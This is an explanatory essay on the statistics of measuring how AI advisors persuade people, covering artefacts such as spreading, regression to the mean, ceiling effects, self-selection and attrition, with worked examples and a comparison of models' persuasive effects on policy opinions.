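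### When a more accurate rating looks like persuasion

Suppose a woman's true rating of a job offer is 8 out of 10, but she answers hastily and records a 6. She then speaks warmly of the job to an AI advisor, which agrees that she should take it. Afterwards she records an 8. Her preference hasn't changed, only the accuracy of her rating, but comparing the two ratings would make it seem that the advice had raised her preference by 2 points.

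A man also records a 6, but his true rating is 4. He tells the advisor his doubts, it advises him to decline, and he then records a 4. He too seems to have moved 2 points toward the advice. If half of the participants are like her and half are like him, the average rating stays at 6, yet everyone appears to have followed the advisor.

Adjusting for the pre-rating would not reveal the mistake, because both of them recorded a 6 and the advisor learned something from the conversation that the pre-rating didn't capture. An ordinary no-advice control group doesn't solve the problem either. Its members' ratings also become more accurate, with some rising and others falling, but researchers don't know what advice each person would have received, so they can't tell whether a rating moved towards or away from it.

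Psychologists had a similar problem when studying how choosing something affects how much people like it. In the free-choice experiment, which dates from 1956, participants rank a set of items, choose between two of them, and rank the set again. The chosen item usually rises in the ranking and the rejected one falls. Researchers took this "spreading" as evidence that people change their preferences to justify a choice to themselves.

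In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that spreading would occur even if preferences never changed. Their argument assumes only that rankings and choices both partly reflect people's preferences, and that rankings are imperfect. Someone who ranks one picture above another but then chooses the lower one probably ranked them wrongly at first. Their second ranking is likely to correct the mistake, whether or not choosing changed their preferences.

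In a test of this, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice. They also chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. A random half chose between the two rankings, and the other half chose after both. If spreading were purely a reaction to choosing, it would appear only among the students who chose before the second ranking.

Students who made their choice between the two rankings moved the chosen print up an average of 2.20 places relative to the rejected one. Students who had not yet chosen moved the print they would later choose up an average of 1.75 places relative to the one they would later reject. The difference of 0.45 places has a standard error of about 0.67, so there was no clear sign that choosing had any effect.

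The results for the 40 students who chose last show where the 1.75 comes from. The 29 who later chose the print they had ranked 7th had already moved it up by 1.14 places relative to the other print. The 11 who later chose the print they had ranked 9th had moved that one up by 3.36 places. Counting every movement towards the later choice as positive gives

(29 × 1.14 + 11 × 3.36) / 40 = 1.75.

If researchers didn't know the later choices, they would measure how far the 7th print moved relative to the 9th for everyone:

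(29 × 1.14 − 11 × 3.36) / 40 = −0.10.

Both calculations use the same rankings from the students. The changes in those rankings almost cancel out, but they appear to show an effect when the later choice determines which direction counts as positive. The same problem arises when movement "towards the advice" counts as positive and the advisor has followed the user's preference.

Many researchers had excluded people who chose the item they had ranked lower, and compared the rest with a control group that made no such choice. When Chen and Risen analysed their own data this way, they found a significant effect of choosing (p = 0.046), which they knew was spurious. Dropping participants who rejected an AI's advice would cause a similar problem, because the advised group would lose people whose preferences conflicted with the advice, while the control group would keep similar people.

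Choosing may still have some effect on preferences. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places when the choice came between the rankings and 0.94 when it came last. About half of the apparent effect was therefore an artefact, and the evidence for the other half was borderline (p = 0.06). Johansson et al. (2013) found that choices can affect later preferences. They used choice blindness, a method in which experimenters secretly switch what a person chose and many people don't notice. Because the experimenters decide what the person believes she chose, that belief can't simply reflect what she already preferred.

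In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be rescued. The three assumptions don't always produce spreading. This doesn't change the finding that students' rankings spread before they had made the choice. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also note that spreading occurs in other designs that should not have the flaw.

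### Fixing the advice in advance

Choosing the target option at random before the conversation also prevents people's corrections to their own ratings from being mistaken for persuasion. Suppose 100 people all rate a job offer 6, but the true rating is 8 for half of them and 4 for the other half. A coin toss assigns each person an advisor that promotes either accepting or declining. Of the roughly 50 people whose advisor promotes accepting, about 25 later correct their rating to 8 and about 25 correct it to 4. Their average movement towards the advice is about zero, as it is for the people advised to decline. Any movement beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the advice.

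Researchers need to fix only the direction of the advice. The advisor can still tailor its arguments to the user, as a human salesperson would, and any extra influence it gains by doing so is part of the effect being measured. However, researchers have to analyze the results using the target option they assigned, even when the advisor ends up agreeing with the user instead.

To measure how an ordinary chatbot affects people when nobody tells it what to recommend, researchers can adapt Chen and Risen's design. One random group rates the options, consults the chatbot and rates them again. The other rates the options twice and then consults the chatbot. The researchers then know what advice everyone received, including the people who gave both ratings before hearing it.

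Suppose one group consults the advisor between two ratings, and its ratings move 1.4 points towards the advice. Another group consults the advisor after both ratings, and its ratings move 0.9 points towards advice it hasn't yet heard. Only the 0.5-point difference can be an effect of the advice, assuming that giving the second rating before the consultation doesn't change what people tell the advisor. Chen and Risen checked the equivalent assumption by comparing how often their two groups chose the print they had first ranked lower, and the rates were similar (30% and 28%).

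To study sycophancy itself, researchers have to vary it at random. Conlon and Schwardmann did this by changing the chatbot's instructions. Researchers could also leave the user's leaning out of the opening message in a random half of the conversations. Comparing the two halves would show the effect of the advisor knowing the leaning from the start, although users could still reveal it later.

### When people decide whether to ask

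In most trials, researchers decide who consults an advisor, which removes the effect of self-selection. But the average then includes people who would never ask an AI model about a job offer, and they may respond differently from people who would.

Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, proposed adding a third randomly assigned group to the treatment and control groups, whose members choose whether to receive the treatment. Researchers can then estimate the average effect on everyone, the effect on people who would choose the treatment, and the effect on those who would not.

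Suppose everyone gives the job offer a final rating out of 10. The average is 5.0 in the group without advice and 6.0 in the group that has to consult an AI advisor. In the choice group, 60% ask for advice and the overall average is 5.3.

The choice group should differ from the no-advice group only because 60% of its members got advice. Those people therefore account for the whole difference of 0.3 points. Dividing by their share, as in the formulas on RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, gives the average effect on them:

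(5.3 − 5.0) / 0.6 = 0.5.

The choice group differs from the group that had to consult the advisor only because 40% of its members did not get advice. The effect on people who would not ask is

(6.0 − 5.3) / 0.4 = 1.75.

The two effects average to one point overall: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.75 = 1.0. In this example, the advice has more influence on the people who would normally avoid it. A trial without a choice group would measure only the one-point average, which is twice the effect on the people who would use the advice.

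Researchers can also see how misleading a simple comparison within the choice group would be. Suppose participants who asked for advice rated the job 6.1 on average, and those who didn't ask rated it 4.1. The trial then implies the following averages.

| | Without advice | With advice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would ask (60%) | 5.6 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| People who would not ask (40%) | 4.1 | 5.85 | 1.75 |
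| Everyone | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The gap between people who asked about the job and people who did not is 2.0 points. Advice caused only 0.5 points of it. The other 1.5 points are selection bias, because people who already liked the job more were more likely to ask about it.

### What the calculation assumes

These formulas require the three groups to be comparable, which random assignment ensures on average. *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2019) sets out two further assumptions. The first is that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. This assumption would fail if participants told each other what their advisors said. The second is that advice has the same effect on a person whether she chose it or the researchers assigned it.

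The assumption that having a choice does not itself affect ratings may well fail for AI advice. People who have to consult an advisor may be annoyed or ask lazy questions, while people who chose it may listen more closely. Having a choice could also affect people who turn the advice down. Small violations matter because the formulas divide by the share of people who asked or did not ask, which magnifies any error. If being free to choose raised everyone's rating by 0.2 points, the choice group's average would have been 5.1 without that increase. The effect of advice would then be 0.17 instead of 0.5 for people who would ask, and 2.25 instead of 1.75 for the others.

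The same division also magnifies random error. With 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 0.28 for the overall effect, about 0.47 for the effect on people who would ask, and 0.71 for the effect on those who would not. The difference between their effects, 1.25 points, has a standard error of about 1.0, so this trial couldn't show that they respond differently. Researchers would need roughly 530 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference.

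The same loss of precision occurs with real data. The software guide *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments* gives an example that uses Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama. The estimated overall effect was −5.6 (standard error 5.1). The estimate was −9.5 (standard error 13.1) for those inclined to choose the treatment and −3.4 (standard error 7.1) for the rest.

People often misjudge what they would do, so asking them beforehand whether they would want advice, and then randomly assigning everyone, can be unreliable. Knox and colleagues therefore record everyone's stated preference, then randomly decide who is assigned a treatment and who chooses freely. Researchers can then check how often stated preferences match real choices in the group that chose.

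They used this design with 3,023 Americans to study partisan television news. De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019) used a similar one to ask whether partisan media polarise their audiences or attract people who are already polarised, a question that also applies to AI advice. In *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, Srinivasan (2025) proposed a design that estimates how the effect of a political message varies with how inclined people are to watch it, rather than dividing them into two groups.

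### When there are several advisors to choose from

A choice between advice and no advice gives exact formulas, but a choice among three or more options usually doesn't. Suppose people can ask an AI advisor, ask a friend or decide alone. In the choice group, 50% pick the AI, 20% the friend and 30% neither. The researchers want to know how the people who picked the AI would have rated the job if they had talked to a friend instead.

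In a group where everyone has to talk to a friend, the average rating is 6.0. In the choice group, people who picked a friend gave the job an average of 7.0. They make up 20% of the population, so they contribute 0.2 × 7.0 = 1.4 to the average of 6.0. The other two kinds of people contribute the remaining 4.6:

0.5 × (average for people who prefer the AI) + 0.3 × (average for people who prefer to decide alone) = 4.6.

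One equation can't determine two unknown averages. If people who prefer to decide alone would give the job 0 after talking to a friend, the average for people who prefer the AI is 9.2. If they would give it 10, that average is 3.2. Without further information, the researchers know only that the average for people who prefer the AI is between 3.2 and 9.2. The earlier example gave exact answers because, with two options, each equation has only one unknown.

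Stated preferences can narrow the range. If everyone who said they would pick the AI did, researchers could look at how people with that preference responded in the group that had to talk to a friend. But some people choose differently from what they said. Knox and colleagues show how to calculate the range without assuming that these mismatches are harmless, and how it shrinks as stated preferences predict real choices better.

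### Do people choose advisors who agree with them?

If people pick advisors they expect to agree with, differences in preferences between the users of different advisors mostly reflect the preferences those users already had. The evidence on whether people choose AI advisors this way is mixed.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values. Participants then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. For each dilemma, they saw replies from three AI advisors and chose the advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. The researchers used the questionnaire to work out which decision each participant's values favoured.

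| Advisor | How it would advise someone who values friendship over achievement | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Shares her values and recommends the decision they favour | Go to the party, because it shows you care | 31% |
| Recommends that decision for other reasons | Go to the party, because it strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Shares her values but recommends the opposite | Stay at home, because friendships last when you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

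This at first seems to be evidence against the idea that people choose advisors who agree with them, since the most popular advisor recommended the opposite of what people's values favoured. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want a different view that is based on values they share.

Another explanation is that participants may have picked advisors that agreed with what they already wanted to do. The researchers inferred the favoured decision from a general questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would do in each dilemma. Someone who cares more about friendship than achievement may still want to stay at home that evening. Only one of the three advisors recommended staying at home, so anyone who wanted to do that and looked for agreement had to pick it. If 40% of people preferred the option that seemed to conflict with their values, and everyone picked an advisor that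 agreed with them, the shares would look much like those in the table. Recording people's preferences before they saw the replies would have separated the two explanations.

Participants later chose among the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what they would recommend. Compared with the earlier choices, the share choosing the advisor that agreed with them on both values and decision rose by 12.9 percentage points relative to the share choosing the one that shared only their values. But no advisor was reliably the favourite in the new tasks. Participants could also decline all three advisors, and did so in 12% of choices when the task was to consult one. People with more sharply ranked values declined more often, which suggests that people who consult an AI may have less settled preferences than those who don't. This result was exploratory, however, and someone with firmly held values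 may not have a firm preference about a particular decision.

Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign that people seek agreement. After a conversation, they asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, and carried out the choice for a random 1% of them. People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more supportive chatbot again than the ordinary one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But both chatbots usually supported the user, so the result shows only that people didn't want more support than they already got.

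The researchers also asked people, before each decision, whether they would rather discuss this task or a later one with an AI. Participants were more likely to want help with complex tasks and tasks that had a right answer, and less likely to want it with moral ones. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings at least as much in the tasks they wanted to discuss as in the others. Because participants were choosing between tasks, their answers don't show who would avoid AI advice altogether.

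A trial can let people choose their advisor and still measure its influence. Participants first state their preference, such as whether to accept a job, and pick an advisor from short descriptions. A coin toss then decides which option that advisor will promote. People who pick different advisors may differ in many ways, but among those who pick the same one, the people advised to accept the job are comparable with the people advised to decline it. Researchers can therefore measure how much each advisor influences the people who chose it. They can't directly compare how persuasive the advisors are, because a more influential advisor may simply have attracted people who are easier to persuade.

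## Calculating the size of the effect

Researchers can calculate the effect of advice from a single trial in three ways, which often give different answers. Suppose 200 people rate an electric car from 1 to 10. A random half then consult an AI advisor that promotes the car, the other half consult nobody, and everyone rates the car again.

| | Average pre-rating | Average post-rating | Average change |
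|---|---|---|---|
| Advised | 5.3 | 6.1 | +0.8 |
| No advice | 5.7 | 5.6 | −0.1 |

By chance, the advised group liked the car 0.4 points less than the unadvised group at the start. The difference in post-ratings, 6.1 − 5.6 = 0.5, does not adjust for this. The difference in change scores (post-rating minus pre-rating) does, and is 0.8 − (−0.1) = 0.9. This adjustment is correct only if the advised group would have stayed 0.4 points behind without advice.

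The remaining method estimates how much of a starting gap persists. Researchers fit the equation

post-rating = a + b × pre-rating + c × group,

where "group" is 1 for advised people and 0 for everyone else, so c is the advice effect. Statisticians call this analysis of covariance. If people who start one point apart end up 0.7 points apart on average, b is 0.7. Without advice, the advised group would then have finished 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 points behind. It finished 0.5 points ahead, so the adjusted effect is 0.78.

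*The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that using change scores sets b to 1, which is rarely its real value. Using post-ratings alone sets b to 0. If b is 0.7, change scores overcorrect, because a group that happens to start low will catch up a little on its own, and that gain is counted as persuasion.

All three methods give the right answer on average over many random assignments. In a single trial, they can give different answers about whether there is an effect, so a researcher who chooses a method after seeing the results can pick the one with the most flattering result. If the researchers registered an analysis plan beforehand, readers can compare the published analysis with it.

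### Which method is most precise

The methods also differ in how much random variation they leave in the data. Let σ be the standard deviation of the ratings, assumed to be the same before and after the advice, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's two ratings. With 100 people per group, the standard error of the estimated effect is √(2/100 × remaining variance). Here are the results for σ = 2.

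| Method | Variance left over | Standard error, ρ = 0.7 | Standard error, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-ratings | σ² | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Change scores | 2σ²(1 − ρ) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Adjusted post-ratings | σ²(1 − ρ²) | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Subtracting the pre-rating removes lasting differences between people, such as a general fondness for cars, but it adds the random error in the pre-rating. When ρ is below 0.5, subtracting adds more variation than it removes, so change scores give a less precise estimate than the post-rating alone. The adjusted method subtracts only the fraction of the pre-rating that predicts the post-rating, so it is at least as precise as either alternative.

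In practice, ρ is often close to the point where change scores stop helping. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) found an average of 0.50 across 464 such correlations from 20 health trials. Correlations were lower when more time had passed between assessments. In trials of AI advice, participants are usually asked again within minutes, so the correlations should be higher. In the charity-donation experiment, ρ was about 0.83.

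Adjusting for the pre-rating adds a little uncertainty, because researchers have to estimate b. Senn, König and Posch (2026), in *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance*, calculate that with 20 participants, this adds only 0.7% to the variance of the test statistic. A chance imbalance in pre-ratings adds further uncertainty, which researchers can reduce by assigning advisors separately among people with high and low pre-ratings. If they do so, they should still adjust for the pre-rating, or they will overstate the uncertainty.

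### Extreme ratings become milder

Suppose the average rating is 5.5 on both occasions and ρ is 0.7. People who first rated the car 9 were 3.5 points above the average. With no advice, their second ratings will average 0.7 × 3.5 = 2.45 points above it, or 7.95. Some of them love the car, but others gave it a 9 because they were in a good mood or had just seen an advertisement, and those people rate it lower the second time.

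Now suppose the advice raises everyone's rating by exactly half a point.

| First rating | Second rating without advice | Second rating with advice | Change among advised people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.05 | 3.55 | +1.55 |
| 9 | 7.95 | 8.45 | −0.55 |

The advice has the same effect on everyone. But if the researchers report results only for people who received it, those who initially disagreed with the advice will seem to have moved more than a point and a half towards it, and those who agreed will seem to have moved away. The researchers might wrongly conclude that AI advice works best on people who disagree with it, or that it pulls everyone towards the middle. Even without advice, the correlation between people's first rating and their change would be −0.39.

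Less extreme opponents show the same pattern. If the ratings follow a bell curve, people who start below 5.5 rise by an average of 0.48 points without advice, which is almost as much as the real effect.

Counting people who cross the midpoint has the same weakness. With these numbers, 25% of people who start below 5.5 end above it without advice, compared with 36% with advice. The advice caused only 11 points of that 36%, so a paper that reports the full 36% as the effect makes it look more than three times as large as it is. Google DeepMind's measure of belief flips avoids this problem because the researchers also counted flips in the group that read cards.

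*The need to control for regression to the mean* (Yu and Chen, 2015) shows that a standard analysis can find conformity to opinions that participants never saw. Thirteen students each rated the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, the screen showed a black box that supposedly hid the average rating of 200 other students. In fact, a computer had chosen the hidden number, which was equal to the student's rating or up to three points higher or lower. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again, and the analysis found that their ratings had moved towards the hidden numbers (p < 0.001).

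This happened because the hidden number could not go above 8, the top of the scale. Highly rated faces therefore tended to get lower numbers, and high ratings tend to fall anyway. When Yu and Chen adjusted for the first rating, the slope linking the hidden numbers to the changes fell from 0.082 to 0.005, a value that chance could easily explain. An advisor that always argues against the user's first answer creates the same pattern.

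Researchers can correct for this by splitting the control group in the same way and subtracting its change. In the example above, this gives 3.55 − 3.05 = 0.5 for opponents and 8.45 − 7.95 = 0.5 for supporters. They can also ask for two pre-ratings, as *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests for pain trials. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, using one to decide who counts as an opponent and measuring the change from the other removes most of the false movement.

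### Ratings that cannot go any higher

An advisor can't raise a rating that is already at the top of the scale. Suppose its advice would otherwise raise everyone's rating of a car by one point on a scale that ends at 10. If 30 out of 100 people already rate the car 10 and nobody rates it between 9 and 10, the average rises by 0.7. If only 5 out of 100 people rate a less popular car 10, its average rises by 0.95. The advisor seems better at promoting the less popular car, although its influence on preferences is the same.

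Readers should suspect a ceiling when the average is close to the top of the scale, when ratings are less spread out after the advice, or when the effect is smallest among people who were keenest before the advice. Many papers give only averages, which can hide a large group of people who gave the highest rating.

Adjusting for the pre-rating makes the estimate more precise but cannot recover a change the scale didn't record. *Longitudinal randomised controlled trials in rehabilitation post-stroke* gives an example with real patients. When the analysis included patients who were already doing well, the estimated benefit fell from 0.107 to 0.019 without adjustment, and from 0.112 to 0.047 with it. The standard errors were around 0.06, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't prove it.

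It is better to prevent ceiling effects, which researchers can do by running a small pilot and choosing options that few people rate at the extremes, or by asking how much more people would pay for one option than another, which has no upper limit. Randomly choosing which option the advisor promotes also helps, because someone who gives the car a 10 can still shift toward its rival when the advisor promotes the rival.

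### Several answers from the same person

Many trials ask each participant about several decisions. Someone who trusts AI models may follow the advice every time, so her three answers carry less information than one answer from each of three people. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between them is r, the variance of the estimate is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor of

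1 + (m − 1)r.

If each person gives three answers and those answers have a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the average is 1.8 times what it would be if all the answers were independent. Three hundred answers from 100 people then give about as much information as 167 independent answers. If an analysis ignores this correlation and gets a p-value of 0.02, the correct value is about 0.08.

The mistake is easy to spot when a test has more observations than participants, as in Sabour and colleagues' main tests. The simplest correction is to average each person's answers and analyse one number per person. Researchers can also use standard errors that allow for clustering, or a model with a separate term for each person.

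The formula assumes that each participant has the same advisor throughout. If a participant has a different advisor for each decision, researchers can compare the advisors' effects on the same person. This is often more precise, but advice from one advisor may affect how the participant responds to the next.

### A few topics standing for many

People are usually interested in how AI advice affects decisions in general, but a trial covers only a few of them. Suppose an advisor's effect varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and a trial with two topics has a standard error of 0.20 from its participants. If the topics are a random sample, the standard error for a typical topic is

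√(0.20² + 0.4²/2) = 0.35.

Recruiting a million people would only reduce this to 0.28. Keeping the number of participants the same but spreading them over 12 topics would reduce it to 0.23.

A paper overgeneralizes if it tests only one or two topics but makes a claim about AI advice as a whole in its title or abstract. A narrow confidence interval does not justify the broader claim, because it covers only the topics tested. *DeliberationBench* (2026) is a better example because its experiment paired each of six AI models with each of 12 topics.

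An estimate can become much less certain when researchers treat the effects they measured as a sample of possible effects. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le had Claude Sonnet 4.5 argue about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. It raised support by 31.4 percentage points among opponents and lowered it by 7.1 points among supporters, each with a standard error of 2.3 points. When the researchers treated these two effects as a sample, the average was 19.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.5 to 43.1.

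If researchers can afford only a few topics, they should limit their conclusions to those topics and report the result for each one.

### Many outcomes

A trial might measure ratings, choices, confidence, trust in the advisor and willingness to pay. If the advice affects none of them and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

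A warning sign of selective reporting is an abstract that features one outcome when the methods section lists several, or an outcome that differs from the registered plan. Researchers can name a single main outcome in advance or combine several into an index. They can also require stronger evidence, for example a p-value below 0.05/5 = 0.01 for each of five outcomes. This threshold is stricter than necessary when the outcomes are closely related.

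### People who leave after assignment

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but more people can drop out of one group than another. Suppose the advice about the electric car has no effect, and the 100 people in each group would give final ratings that average 5.5. In the advised group, 20 people who dislike the car get tired of the advisor and quit before giving a final rating. Their ratings would have averaged 3. The other 80 average (550 − 60)/80 = 6.1, so the advice appears to raise ratings by 0.6 points.

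If a paper gives only the number of people it analysed, readers can't tell whether more people dropped out of one group than another. They should look for the number assigned to each group and the number who gave a final rating. They should also check for exclusions that could apply to only one group, such as removing people who didn't finish the conversation. Similar ages and politics among the remaining participants are only weak evidence that the groups are still comparable, since people may have left because of how they reacted to the advice.

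The best protection against bias from dropouts is to ask everyone for a final rating, including people who abandon the conversation. Adjusting for the pre-rating removes the bias if, among people with the same pre-rating, the chance of leaving doesn't depend on what their final rating would be. Without that assumption, researchers can calculate the lowest and highest possible effects. If the 20 missing people would all have rated the car 1, the advised group's average would be 5.1, and if they would all have rated it 10, it would be 6.9. The effect is therefore between −0.4 and 1.4 points.

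When few people leave a study, the range of possible effects is narrow. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, the final answer was missing for 2.0% of people assigned to Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25% of those who got no persuasion. Claude's estimated effect on minimum-wage opinions was 15.9 percentage points, and missing answers could change it by at most about 2 points. They matter more for Claude's 1.8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had 1.5% of answers missing. For their second experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le report the share of missing answers for each AI model (2.7% to 3.2%) but not for the control group.

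### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a point at the usual 5% significance level, again with σ = 2. The formula that Walters and colleagues give for post-ratings is

n per group = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 252.

For the other methods, they multiply this by 2 − 2ρ or 1 − ρ².

| Method | People per group, ρ = 0.7 | People per group, ρ = 0.4 |
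|---|---|---|
| Post-ratings | 252 | 252 |
| Change scores | 151 | 302 |
| Adjusted post-ratings | 129 | 211 |

The accuracy of these numbers depends on researchers' guesses about the correlation and the standard deviation. If they recruit 129 people per group because they expect a correlation of 0.7 and it turns out to be 0.4, their chance of detecting the effect falls from 80% to 59%. The standard deviation matters even more. Walters and colleagues describe a trial of exercise for shoulder pain in which researchers first planned for 91 people per group. A pilot study then suggested a smaller standard deviation, which cut the number to 45, and adjusting for the first score cut it to 34.

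Asking for a pre-rating can also weaken the effect. If it reduces the effect by 20%, as in the political experiments described earlier, researchers need to detect a difference of 0.4 points instead of 0.5. This requires 201 people per group if ρ = 0.7. If one in ten drops out, they have to recruit 224 per group. A trial with a misaligned advisor, a neutral advisor and no advice would need 672 people in total.

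*Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the expected gain in precision assumes that the extra questions don't cause any participants to drop out. With ρ = 0.7, the trial would have to lose nearly half its participants to cancel the gain in precision from the pre-rating. With ρ = 0.4, losing 16% would cancel it.

In many trials, researchers also test whether advice affects some people more than others. If supporters and opponents are equally common, researchers need four times as many people to detect a half-point difference between the effects on the two groups as they need to detect a half-point average effect.

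### How many people the advice influenced

An average effect of half a point could mean that the advice moved everyone by half a point, or that it moved one person in ten by five points and left the rest alone. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) explains why even a perfect randomised trial can't distinguish these cases. The trial shows how ratings are distributed with and without advice, but not which ratings in the two distributions belong to the same person.

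Researchers can still calculate the possible range. Suppose a share p₁ of people choose option A with advice and a smaller share p₀ choose it without. The advice then moved at least a share p₁ − p₀ of people to A, and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀. In the earlier invented trial with options A and B, the advice could have changed between 10 and 70 choices in a hundred, counting both directions. *What's the Harm?* (2022) studies the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off, and how information about people from before the treatment can narrow the possible range of that share.

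Knowing people's prior preferences is especially useful here. In that trial, 55 people in each group initially favoured A. Suppose the final choices split as follows.

| Prior preference | Chose A without advice | Chose A with advice | Moved to A by the advice | Moved away from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (55 people) | 50 | 52 | 2 to 5 | 0 to 3 |
| B (45 people) | 10 | 18 | 8 to 18 | 0 to 10 |
| Everyone | 60 | 70 | 10 to 23 | 0 to 13 |

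Among people who favoured A, only five would have chosen B without advice, so it can't have moved more than five of them to A. Adding up the rows, the advice changed between 10 and 36 choices, so knowing people's prior preferences roughly halves the upper limit. (These figures ignore sampling error, which widens both ranges.)

The ranges are usually wider for ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 and the advice raises the average from 5.5 to 6.0, it may have raised the ratings of anywhere from 10% to 100% of people. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the general formulas and corrects an earlier version that was not the best possible. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) covers scales with a limited number of ordered answers, like most rating scales.

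Researchers can get a single number if they assume that advice doesn't change how people rank by rating, so the person with the tenth-highest rating without advice would also have the tenth-highest with it. In this example, this would mean that everyone's rating moved by half a point. But the data can't confirm the assumption, and it fails if some people react against the advice.

Papers sometimes report the probability that a random advised person gives a higher rating than a random person from the control group. This probability is 57% here and would be 50% if the advice had no effect. It compares two different people, so it does not mean that the advice influenced 57% of users. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) defines it separately from the probability that a person benefits.

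### Comparing AI models

Chen, Kalla and Le's study, one of the largest comparisons of how persuasive different AI models are, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the second experiment, in November 2025, participants first gave their views on immigrant tuition fees or a higher minimum wage. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to an unrelated video or to one of four models, which argued against the participant's view. The table shows how many percentage points each model moved support toward the position it argued for, compared with participants who started with the same view and watched the video.

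| What the model argued | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For lower tuition fees | 31.4 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 19.1 |
| Against lower tuition fees | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| For a higher minimum wage | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| Against a higher minimum wage | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 |
| Combined estimate | 18.7 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 11.8 |

The combined estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals from 8.7 to 28.6 for Claude and from 5.9 to 17.8 for Grok. The overlap between these intervals is not evidence that the models may be equally persuasive, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the rows, and every model faced the same four tasks. The right comparison subtracts one model's estimate from another's within each row.

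Claude was more persuasive than Grok in all four rows. The average gap, weighted by each row's precision, is 6.7 points with a standard error of about 1.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's average lead over GPT-5 is 2.8 points with a similar standard error, and GPT-5 is ahead in one row. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that Claude was more persuasive than Grok on these issues, but not that it was more persuasive than GPT-5.

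The models' ranking also depends on how the researchers coded the answers. Participants answered on a five-point scale, but the table counts only whether they expressed support. On the full scale, Claude's combined effect was 0.576 points and GPT-5's was 0.563, so the gap almost disappears. In the first experiment, Grok 4 did better than GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage when counting supporters, but worse on the full scale. Counting supporters gives extra weight to people near the dividing line, so a model may do well by persuading them without moving anyone else very far.

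The model's instructions mattered even more. In half the conversations it was simply told to persuade, and in the other half it was told to rely on information.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17.4 | 20.4 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| Rely on information | 20.3 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranked first with the plain instruction and last with the other, so the ranking of models depends on the instructions used. Averaging over two instructions doesn't show what a determined user could get from each model by trying twenty.

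Chen, Kalla and Le did not assign the models' tactics at random, so differences in tactics may not explain the ranking. Participants changed their views more in conversations where the model urged them to act, for example by signing a petition, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. But a model may suggest a petition because the participant is already starting to agree.

The comparison between models is valid because the researchers randomly assigned the models at the same time, to similar people, with the same topics, instructions, outcome and control group. They also checked that the models did the task, and found only one refusal in the second experiment. The comparison between arguing for and against a policy is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign which side a model argued. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for a policy,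 but they did so only with people who opposed it, and those people may have been easier to persuade.

Figures from different studies usually lack all of these safeguards. For example, the control group in Chen, Kalla and Le's study watched a video, while the one in *DeliberationBench* chatted with an AI model about travel. Six of the 12 topics in *DeliberationBench* concerned how people interact with chatbots, so the travel chat itself might have changed people's views. The same model would probably appear to have a smaller effect when compared with Google DeepMind's one-sided cards than with a video about something else.

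Studies also measure different outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven studies whose outcomes included changes in attitude, intentions to act, compliance, and how persuasive people thought a message was. Researchers often put such results on a common scale by dividing each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome. But a person can find a message persuasive without changing their mind, so effects on the same scale may still measure different things.

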